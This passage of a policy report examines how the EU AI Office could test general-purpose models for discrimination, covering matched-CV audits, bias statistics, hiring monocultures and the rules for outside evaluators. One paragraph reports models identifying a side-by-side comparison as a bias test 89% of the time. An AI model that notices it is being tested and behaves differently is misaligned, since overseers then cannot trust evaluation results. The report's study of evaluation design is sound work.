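A general-purpose model has no single use to test. It may be fair when it ranks CVs but unfair when it summarises medical notes or moderates online comments. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini would get opposite verdicts on bias depending on whether a test asked it to make decisions or complete sentences. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models in nine fields. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better in medical decision support but worse in education.

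Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's bias score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, put questions from two standard bias benchmarks to 13 models. They changed only the layout of the answer options and whether the model gave its answer or its reasons first. Typically, these changes explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's score, depending on the measure. One model's bias score for physical appearance was 0.12 with one format and almost exactly zero, meaning no bias, with another.

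The groups at risk differ from country to country. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested Chilean surnames because a surname in Santiago can signal social class. A test with typically Black and white American names would miss bias based on that signal. It also wouldn't show whether a model disadvantages Roma applicants in Romania, or whether a model that is fair in English is also fair in Romanian.

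A model's bias can do more or less damage depending on how institutions use its output. The same bias does far more damage when a recruiter automatically rejects everyone who scores below a cut-off than when a recruiter reads every CV and treats the model's score as a hint.

### When a bias becomes a systemic risk

If one biased recruiter rejects an applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if the other employers use the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how one firm after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition.

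Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one supplier, pymetrics, which scores people on computer games rather than their CVs. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for every one. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, about one in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten.

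Part of that difference arises simply because applicants vary in ability, and a weak one will often fail everywhere. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the supplier's models, and even the least successful got a positive recommendation from 52 of them. The shared supplier therefore didn't shut anyone out completely, but applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

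Language models can have a similar effect even when employers choose different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, they would pick the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% still got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, but the researchers also found that different models, especially the more accurate ones, tend to make the same mistakes, so changing supplier helps less than one might expect.

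A shared model can also benefit successful applicants, because firms still have to fill their vacancies and these applicants get more offers to choose from. In the same study, people who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all firms shared a model. That gain doesn't help people who get no offer, and if they come mainly from one ethnic group, it doesn't answer a complaint about unequal treatment.

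When a model is widely used, its biases can therefore have the reach and spread that the AI Act requires of a systemic risk. The Act also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and whether discrimination meets that test remains disputed, as the argument over the Code showed. Testers can at least establish where a bias comes from. A bias against the same group across several jobs, prompts and languages probably comes from the model, but if it appears only with one recruiter's instructions, that recruiter should fix it.

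### Building a fair comparison

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model disadvantages applicants with Turkish names in Germany. It first chooses a use to test, such as shortlisting for office jobs, and identifies the right at stake, here protection from discrimination based on ethnic origin.

It then defines the groups and decides how to signal them. A handful of names isn't enough, because a name can also suggest age or social class. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used at least 670 different full names for each group in a hiring test and checked whether models recognised the groups. That check is worth copying, since a model can't react to a signal it misses. Names can't signal every group. A test for bias against disabled applicants, for instance, needs another cue in the CV, such as membership of a disability organisation.

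The testers now write matched inputs, which are CVs that differ only in that cue. Mistakes are easy to make. Keita and colleagues changed adjectives as well as names and pronouns, for example by calling women "empathetic" and men "decisive". A follow-up test with identical adjectives showed that names and pronouns explained at most about three fifths of the gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) at first seemed to show that rewording a prompt reversed a racial gap, but the effect disappeared when the researchers noticed that the two groups had received different applications.

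The right measure depends on what the model produces:

- **Selection-rate ratio:** the share of one group that the model selects, divided by the share of the most successful group. It suits yes-or-no decisions.
- **Difference in error rates:** how much more often the model wrongly rejects suitable people from one group, or wrongly accepts unsuitable ones from another. Testers need to know the right answers.
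- **Quality of answers:** whether advice or summaries are equally accurate, complete and respectful for each group. It suits free text but requires more judgment.

Testers should vary the prompt and shuffle the order of applicants, because Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favoured whoever came first in a list. They should also disguise the comparison. When the researchers showed models identical applications side by side and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. As a further safeguard, testers can plant a known bias in some of the data and check that the test detects it.

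Testers need a separate result for each job, because an overall figure can hide gaps in individual jobs. Across all jobs, the pymetrics algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. That is above the 0.8 threshold in the US "four-fifths rule", under which a lower ratio calls for scrutiny if chance is an unlikely explanation. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed that test for Black applicants. Separate results also require a stricter standard of proof when there are many of them, because someone who makes 20 comparisons will find about one "significant" gap by chance even in a fair model.

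The last step is to check the result against real decisions. This is often the hardest part, because it requires sensitive data such as ethnicity, which companies may not have and whose use EU law restricts. Only about 40% of the pymetrics applicants had stated their race. The AI Act makes an exception to these restrictions for finding and correcting bias, and the 2026 Omnibus changed the rules for that exception. A briefing from the European Disability Forum, EDF (2026), discusses the change and warns that biased AI can harm disabled people.

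### What a gap of 4.5 points proves

In the German example, suppose the model shortlists 300 of 1,000 CVs with German names and 255 of 1,000 otherwise identical ones with Turkish names. The selection rates are 30% and 25.5%, so the ratio is 0.85 and the gap is 4.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for the gap is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.255 × 0.745 / 1,000) ≈ 0.039

The gap is therefore 4.5 points, give or take 3.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 200 CVs per group, the margin would be 8.8 points, and chance alone could explain the same gap. The testers need about 760 CVs per group for a gap of this size to exceed its margin.

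That calculation treats the two sets of CVs as unrelated samples, but here each CV exists in two versions. Suppose the model shortlists both versions of 240 CVs, only the German-named version of 60 and only the Turkish-named version of 15, and rejects both versions of the other 685. All the evidence of a difference comes from the 75 CVs on which the name changed the decision, and the margin of error falls to about 1.7 points. With the same proportions, even 200 pairs would give a margin of 3.7 points, just below the 4.5-point gap. The AI Office should therefore ask companies for results pair by pair, because totals don't show how many decisions the name changed.

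The ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap of 4.5 points could still be illegal under EU equality law, which has no such threshold. Treating someone worse because of their ethnic origin is direct discrimination even if it happens only occasionally. A small gap can also affect many people. If recruiters ran a million applications from people with Turkish names through this model, about 45,000 fewer would reach a shortlist than without the gap.

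### Why fairness measures conflict

The matched test avoids a problem that arises with real applicants, who may differ in their qualifications. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable for a job, but only 40 of 100 in group B, perhaps because group B has had less access to training. A model makes errors at the same rate in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
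| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| All applicants shortlisted | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 86% | 73% |

The model is fair when judged by its error rates but not by its selection rates, whose ratio of 0.79 fails the four-fifths rule. A recruiter could also object that a place on the shortlist is weaker evidence of ability for group B. Shortlisting more people from group B would equalise the selection rates but make the error rates differ. No model that shortlists anyone can satisfy all three measures as long as the groups differ in the share of suitable people. The figures for suitability may themselves be unfair if they come from past hiring decisions.

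Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters most. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, discusses prEN 18283, a draft European standard that will help determine how companies test high-risk AI systems for bias. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. It covers finished systems, so the AI Office will still need to decide for itself what to measure in a general-purpose model.

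Matched tests avoid the conflict because both versions of a CV are equally suitable, but they detect only a model's reaction to the cue that changes. They can miss criteria that look neutral but disadvantage a group. The pymetrics games contained no information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from its models, yet some positions showed large gaps. A thorough evaluation therefore needs to test matched inputs and also examine real outcomes.

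### What recent audits found

Three hiring audits from 2026 reached different results, partly because they tested different models and measured different things. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each, asking whether to call each applicant. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black American name and the other a typically white one. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the rest showed small gaps or none. A gap in either direction is unequal treatment, so a regulator that tests only for bias against minorities would miss some of it.

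Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable gap. However, they used only 12 basic profiles per field, and the test could have missed small gaps in the lending and triage rankings.

Keita and colleagues gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked them to estimate salaries. The models' average estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men. Most of the recent models in the audit by Gao and colleagues had favoured women when deciding whom to call. An employer who checked only the shortlist could therefore overlook a problem with pay.

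The largest gaps came from a credit audit. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with many minority residents, each once with the real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white one of similar income. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of applications when the area was mostly Hispanic but 34.0% of the same applications when it was mostly white. A Mistral model rejected almost equal shares but usually listed more reasons for rejection when the area had many minority residents, so those applicants would have more to fix before reapplying. The test may overstate the danger because the prompt included the percentage of minority residents, which a lender would have little reason to provide.

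*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared models' summaries of male and female versions of 617 older people's care records from London. Llama 3 treated both versions alike. Google's Gemma downplayed women's needs more often than men's, which matters because councils allocate care according to need. The study didn't test whether social workers would have made different decisions after reading the summaries.

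The models with the largest gaps in lending have only seven or eight billion parameters, which puts them far below the systemic-risk threshold. The newer and larger models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested did much better. This suggests that the AI Office could miss the worst discrimination if it examines only the most advanced models. However, all these audits used English, so they are weak evidence of how even the best models treat people in most EU countries.

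### Whether benchmark scores predict bias in use

Providers often report scores on standard bias benchmarks because these are cheap to run. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores predict bias in realistic tasks. They gave seven models three artificial tests of gender stereotypes about jobs and three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. The model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely unrelated to each other.

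Seven models are a small sample, and all of them are now old, but Abdullah X found a similar disconnect between stereotyped associations and actual decisions in eight newer ones. When asked to guess people's status, seven of the eight strongly associated elite Chilean surnames with high status. Yet when the same models chose between equally qualified people for jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, the surname made little or no difference.

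Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that common bias benchmarks rank models differently, so a regulator can't rely on them to decide which model to examine. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) defends benchmarks by pointing out that testing every model in every real use is impractical, particularly when developers first have to adapt the models to a task. A small set of realistic tasks in several EU languages would be a better compromise, and the AI Office has hired an outside consortium for this kind of work.

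### Privacy, free expression and the seriousness of harm

Other rights need different tests. For privacy, testers can give a model the opening of a document from its training data and see whether it supplies someone's address or medical details. They can also check whether it guesses private facts about people. When Abdullah X allowed models to decline to infer status from a surname, four of the eight always declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined for ordinary surnames but guessed for every elite one.

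For freedom of expression, testers can examine how a model moderates comments. The model can miss hate speech, which may drive its targets out of a debate, or delete legitimate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested models on sentences that differed only in the group they attacked. Two models missed hate against women more often than hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The study also cites earlier audits in which moderation systems removed too many replies that opposed hate. A stricter filter would miss less hate but delete more of those replies, so testers need to measure both errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) relays a warning that one dominant model could shape what people may say online around the world, a risk similar to that of many employers sharing one hiring algorithm.

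After testers measure a harm, someone has to judge how serious it is. Mantelero (2026) proposes a method for this in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for the Commission's research department. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), assessors rate likelihood and severity for each right as low, medium, high or very high. The ratings reflect the harm's probability, reach and gravity, and the effort needed to reverse it.

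The method produces no numerical score and doesn't average across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't hide a very high risk to equality. In the German hiring example, an assessor might rate the likelihood as very high if many recruiters use the model, and the severity as medium because a rejected applicant can still apply elsewhere. If most employers use the same model, applying elsewhere no longer helps, and the severity rises to high. Two assessors could still disagree about either rating. The note is advice for researchers who apply for EU funding, not official guidance, but the AI Office could use its scales to explain its priorities.

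### Whether the provider or the deployer should answer

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. A recruiter who screens applicants with AI software is one example.

The main argument for holding the model's provider responsible is that only the provider can retrain the model. Deployers can instruct it to be fair, but Agarwal and colleagues found that such instructions didn't reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) also reported that many people who develop or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess its risks to rights systematically. A reliable test needs hundreds of applicants from one group, which a small recruiter may never see. When a provider updates its model, the results can change for every customer at once.

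The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that discrimination happens in a particular decision, which the provider doesn't make and may not know about. The employer chooses the criteria and the cut-off and can see who gets hired. Employers using pymetrics even chose which of their current staff the algorithm should treat as examples of success. Lum and colleagues' results also count against relying on the provider alone, because a model that does well in one realistic use may do badly in another. A provider that was held responsible for every use might forbid customers to use its model for hiring, even though the model could be fairer than human recruiters in some cases.

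Under Article 27 of the Act, some deployers must themselves assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT*, lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and insurance. Ordinary private employers are not on the list. The duty does not start until 2 December 2027.

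Courts have begun to examine organisations other than the one that makes the final decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agency's automated credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a US judge allowed a class action alleging discrimination to proceed against Workday, which supplies hiring software to other companies.

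The most workable way to divide the testing is by what each company controls. The model's provider should test common, foreseeable uses in its customers' main languages, share the results with those customers and warn them when an update changes the results. The deployer should test its own version of the system and monitor the system's decisions. If neither does so, each can blame the other, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out who is right.

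### What equality and data protection bodies can do

National equality bodies can rule against a biased algorithm without relying on the AI Act. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a large gender gap in who saw the advertisements, Napolitano reports. Outsiders can therefore start a case by testing a product, provided they can observe its results.

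Article 77 of the AI Act is meant to help when they can't. It lets authorities that protect fundamental rights demand documents that the Act requires companies to keep about high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. If the documents aren't enough to show whether someone has broken equality law, the rights authority can ask the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, to organise a test of the system. This power is limited for now because companies don't have to produce most of those documents until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

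The scope of the power is also disputed. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) welcomes parts of a draft EU note on Article 77, including broad access to documents and joint investigations, but warns that other parts could narrow the power too much. The Omnibus proposal aimed to simplify cooperation between fundamental rights authorities and market surveillance authorities. The EU's data protection bodies supported that aim but wanted clearer roles, according to Mondaq.

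Data protection authorities have stronger powers under the General Data Protection Regulation. They can demand information from a company, order it to stop processing personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. They can act against an employer or a model's provider, but only if the case involves personal data, as a biased shortlist of real applicants does. A test with invented CVs doesn't involve personal data, so it can justify an investigation but can't replace evidence about real people.

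The AI Office depends on these bodies for cases it does not supervise itself. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists systems used by financial institutions among the exceptions to the office's powers, even when the same company made both the system and the model. The office could therefore address a bank's biased lending tool only through the underlying model. It would have good grounds to do so if equality bodies in several countries found the same bias in different tools built on that model.

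## Outside evaluators hired by the regulator

An evaluation may need a virologist, a specialist in breaking into networks or someone who knows how recruiters in Romania screen applicants. The AI Office's small technical team can't include every kind of expert. Before the enforcement powers began, Commission vice-president Virkkunen was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA gives the Commission some support on cybersecurity, but the Commission has to hire outside experts for much of the other work.

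### Three ways to appoint an evaluator

Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts, either people or organisations, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of the procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 allows three routes:

- **A call and a standing list:** the Commission invites experts to apply and selects them by criteria set out in the call. It can keep a list of experts and later choose from it without a new selection.
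- **The scientific panel:** the Commission can appoint members of the panel directly.
- **Public procurement:** the Commission can buy evaluations through a tender, under the financial rules that govern its other purchases.

The panel is the quickest source of evaluators in an urgent case because its members are already in place. But appointing a member brings in one person, not a team of engineers or a laboratory. The European Commission reported that in late November 2026 the members were still working out the scope of their first tasks. The panel also issues the alerts that can trigger an evaluation, so a member who helped write an alert and then tested the model would be checking their own suspicion. Article 4 doesn't forbid this, but the Commission would be wise to choose someone else.

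A tender can bring in whole organisations, but it takes much longer. The Commission opened its main tender for this work on 2 May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Two of the winning groups announced their contracts nine months later, and another did so in November 2026.

### The €9.08 million tender

The tender, called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", is worth €9,080,000, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. It has six parts, called lots, and organisations could bid for each separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an adviser at the procurement firm Tendery.ai, gives the value of each lot. The last column shows that value per year over three years, the length of the contracts for Lots 1 and 5.

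| Lot | Subject | Value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | €667,000 |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | €600,000 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | €400,000 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 |

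These amounts come from the tender, and the winning bids may have been lower. The first four lots match the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess. The fifth covers discrimination and other social harms, which are not on the Code's compulsory list, so the AI Office is paying for tests of a risk that a provider may have decided not to examine.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes tasks that the five risk lots share, although the scope of these tasks varies by lot. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to produce scenarios, thresholds and a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm. The contractor then writes new tests that stay "private to the Commission" and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a report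 template, which should make assessments by different people easier to compare.

Throughout the contract, the contractor also briefs the office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of bringing out a model's abilities, and carries out complex evaluations on request. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

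Lot 6 supports the other five by paying for software, cloud computing and a method for testing models on many kinds of benchmark, especially those where an agent must carry out a complex task on its own.

### Who won the contracts

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won Lot 1. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), over three years it will give the AI Office threat models, scenario-based tests and assessments of leading models. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, contribute threat modelling, knowledge of CBRN weapons and test engineering.

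Capgemini, a French consulting company, leads the group for Lot 2 of the 2025 tender. Its press release lists four tasks under the contract (Capgemini, 2026): modelling new cyberattack risks, developing evaluation tools, designing technical methods for checking compliance, and carrying out evaluations on demand. The AI Act doesn't require models to pass an audit by the regulator before release, and a service contract can't add that requirement. However, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before highly capable models are deployed in the EU.

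Capgemini's partners are Wavestone, another consulting firm, and LNE, France's public laboratory for measurement and testing. The announcement came on 5 November 2026, three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and gave no start date for the work. If the work also began in the autumn, the AI Office had to deal with the summer's break-ins without its contracted cyber evaluators.

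FAR.AI also has a smaller role in Lot 4, as a subcontractor testing models for harmful manipulation. It is less clear who leads that lot or who won Lots 3 and 6.

### The contract on discrimination and other social harms

Technopolis Group, a research and consulting firm, won Lot 5 with the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, the consultancies WIK-Consult and Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Work began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The group will develop an approach to risk modelling, tools for identifying and assessing risks, a "technical compliance toolkit", and a monitoring system with regular reports. It will also evaluate models when the AI Office asks.

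Technopolis hasn't explained these products in detail, but an invented hiring case shows how they could fit together. A simple risk model could estimate how many places on shortlists a minority loses each year because of a model's bias:

lost places = applications × share screened with the model × share from the minority × gap in selection rates

Suppose employers in one country receive 20 million applications a year. Tools built on the model screen 30% of them, 5% of those come from the minority, and the model shortlists equally qualified minority applicants 4.5 percentage points less often. The estimate is:

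20,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.045 = 13,500

The contractor and the AI Office could then set a threshold. If they decided to act if 10,000 places a year were lost, the test would need enough CVs to detect a gap of about 3.3 points (10,000 ÷ 300,000). That figure depends heavily on how widely recruiters use the model. If the true share were 60% instead of 30%, a gap of only 1.7 points would reach the threshold. The provider and its customers are the most likely to know the share, so the office might have to request it before it could interpret the test.

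The compliance toolkit could include checks of the provider's documents, such as whether the provider tested the model in more than one language and reported results for each pair of CVs. If a monitoring report showed that an outside audit had found a new gap, the office could order an evaluation of that model in the languages concerned.

As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published any risk model, test or monitoring report. They have good reasons to keep test questions secret, but fewer to withhold a risk model. Civil society groups and equality bodies could check a published model's assumptions, such as which minorities it covers.

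Technopolis Group also helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. That experience is useful because the firm knows what providers promised and why, but it could also make the firm slower to conclude that the Code neglects a risk. This concern is mild because the independent chairs wrote the Code's text, and the other partners can counter any such reluctance.

### Rules on independence and secrecy

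Article 3 of the procedural regulation governs the independence of the experts whom the Commission appoints. It covers ties with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including companies that aren't under investigation. The Commission must consider:

- whether the evaluator shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a provider;
- whether it has had contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
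- whether it has evaluated models for the Commission before.

The last point is presumably there because an evaluator that depends on repeat work from the Commission may be reluctant to disappoint it. The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so none of them automatically excludes an evaluator. Each evaluator must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

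The secrecy rules are stricter because an evaluator may see a model's weights, source code or security measures. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must assess how well the evaluator can protect such information. The evaluator must maintain that protection throughout the appointment, and the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy continues after the work ends. Evaluators may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

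A provider that thinks an evaluator is unsuitable can send the Commission its reasons, but it has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the evaluator doesn't meet the Act's criteria. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the evaluator's independence, or if the evaluator fails to protect confidential information. The standard for a provider's objection is high, probably to stop companies from delaying evaluations by challenging everyone the Commission picks.

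The rules deal more with an evaluator's ties to companies than with its opinions. SaferAI, a partner in Lot 1, was also behind the July 2026 open letter calling for firm enforcement. A provider facing a fine could argue that SaferAI fails the Act's separate requirement of objectivity. Wanting the law enforced is much weaker evidence of bias than taking money from a competitor, but the Commission could avoid the argument by asking another member of the group to run the tests.

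Article 3 also applies only when the Commission appoints someone to evaluate a model under Article 92. A contractor that runs workshops or writes tests falls under the general procurement rules on conflicts of interest instead. The tender opened more than a year before the Commission adopted the regulation, so it isn't clear whether a contractor would need a separate appointment before evaluating a model for the Commission. Checking the contractor's independence again before each evaluation would be safest, since a firm with no AI companies as customers in 2025 may have several by 2027.

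The AI Office has separately held a workshop on evaluators that work for the companies rather than the regulator. It has also published a report on them, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### An evaluator with two customers

Suppose a small firm is one of five partners in a contract worth €400,000 a year and receives an equal share, €80,000. It also earns €600,000 a year selling bias tests to an AI company, A. This is not improper in itself. Companies need good tests, and the firm's experience with A is part of what makes it useful to the Commission.

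The AI Office should hire a different evaluator for A's model. The firm earns more than seven times as much from A as from the Commission, so it has a strong reason not to upset A. Its results could also be unreliable, because A may have trained its model on the firm's tests.

The choice is less obvious if the model belongs to B, a competitor of A. The contract with A still counts, because Article 3 covers contracts with any provider. B might fear that the firm will be too harsh, or that what it learns about B's model will help A. B can object, but it would struggle to meet the high standard of proof if its only evidence were an invoice. The Commission shouldn't wait for such proof. If an equally capable evaluator without the contract is available, appointing it removes an argument B could later use against a fine.

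If the firm stopped working for A 13 months ago, the Commission can still consider that work, because the regulation sets a period of "at least" 12 months. It should do so if A was the firm's main customer for years.

A promise of future work is harder to deal with. Nothing in Article 3 expressly stops the firm from signing a new contract with A the day after the evaluation ends, and the hope of one could influence its report. The same regulation does require that the Commission be told if an outside expert who read its case file for a company under investigation takes a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. A similar duty for the Commission's own evaluators would at least reveal such moves.

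The AI Office could still use the firm to build tests and have someone without ties to A run them and interpret the results. But the firm would then know the Commission's private tests while selling similar ones to A. Its contract would have to forbid it from reusing the material, and ideally different employees would work for the two customers.

### Objections to relying on contractors

Few organisations can test a leading model for dangerous abilities, and some of them already have several customers. FAR.AI works on two of the six lots. SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the Commission excluded every evaluator with a recent contract from an AI company, it might be left with evaluators who had never worked on the most advanced models. Weighing ties case by case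 is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders need to see which ties the Commission accepted. The Commission publishes the scientific panel's declarations of interest and could do the same for its evaluators.

Public laboratories and universities could also enlarge the pool of evaluators. LNE and TNO already take part, and they don't depend on business from AI companies to survive, as a small testing firm might.

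Another worry is that the AI Office will come to depend on contractors whose work it can't judge. An adviser at Tendery.ai complained that EU tenders for AI usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but not the subject. Tendery.ai helps organisations bid for such tenders, so it had an interest in attracting newcomers. The contract awards only partly support the complaint. Large consultancies won some of the work, alone or jointly, but so did specialists such as FAR.AI, SecureBio and Algorithm Audit.

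Capgemini resembles the kind of contractor the adviser had in mind. It also belongs to a group that provides cybersecurity services to 71 EU institutions, bodies and agencies under a four-year contract, according to Capgemini (2025). Its annual revenue is €22.5 billion, so it hardly depends on a contract worth at most €2 million. Its much larger business of helping clients adopt AI matters more for its independence, because that work may involve contracts with model providers. The Commission would need to examine any such contracts before appointing Capgemini under Article 92.

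The best protection against dependence on contractors is enough expertise inside the AI Office to reject bad work. The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, can't check six contracts alone, so the office also needs staff who can run the tests themselves after the contractors leave. The planned EU evaluation capacity would help, although the European Commission describes its role partly as strengthening third-party assessment. It may therefore shift some of the dependence from private firms to another organisation instead of bringing the work into the office.

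Because the tests are secret, outside researchers can't find mistakes in them. The provider gets some protection if the Commission moves towards a fine. After the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, independent technical experts hired by the provider can usually read the unredacted documents in the file, under strict secrecy. The Commission can withhold its own internal documents and, in exceptional cases, others.

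That doesn't help rejected applicants or the groups that represent them. If the AI Office tests a model and finds no discrimination, no company has a reason to challenge the result. Besides publishing its method, the office could have a second contractor review the secret questions. It could also report results on the public tests that contractors are adding to the framework, because anyone with access to the model can repeat those tests.

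Finally, the budget is small. The Commission estimated that training a single model at the systemic-risk threshold cost tens of millions of euros in early 2025, which is more than the whole tender. If a specialist costs €120,000 a year including overheads, the yearly budget for sociotechnical risks would pay for about three people, who would have to cover discrimination, free expression and other harms in a union with 24 official languages.

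Testing is much cheaper than training, though, and the provider has to supply access to the model. Sending a few thousand invented CVs to a model costs little. Most of the money goes to people who can write realistic applications and check them in each language, and evaluators can reuse much of that work on the next model. Three specialists could plausibly maintain a good hiring test in a handful of languages. They couldn't do the same for lending, health care and online speech across the whole EU, so the AI Office will have to choose which uses and languages to test first or pay for more people.

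## Outside evaluators hired by the companies

The AI Office can't test every model itself, so it will often have to rely on tests that others have run. The Code of Practice requires companies to use external evaluators for some of this testing. Each company chooses its own evaluators and largely controls what they see, so the office has more reason to check their reports than those of experts the Commission appoints.

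### When the Code requires an outside evaluation

Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess every systemic risk it has identified. For each risk, both its own staff and qualified, independent evaluators must test the model. All four compulsory risks therefore normally need an outside evaluation. Discrimination needs internal and outside tests only if the signatory kept it on its list of systemic risks.

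To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They also need good information security and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

The company must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, that can include the model's internal values, its written reasoning, relevant training data, earlier test results and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

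The Code makes two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "reference" model, such as a smaller and cheaper version of it. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences from it that could materially increase the risk.

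This exception has two weaknesses. A reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and a model that qualifies by age may never have had an outside evaluation. The comparison also includes only the differences the company knows about. A smaller model could be weaker on every benchmark and still be more biased against minority applicants, and a company that hadn't tested for bias wouldn't know.

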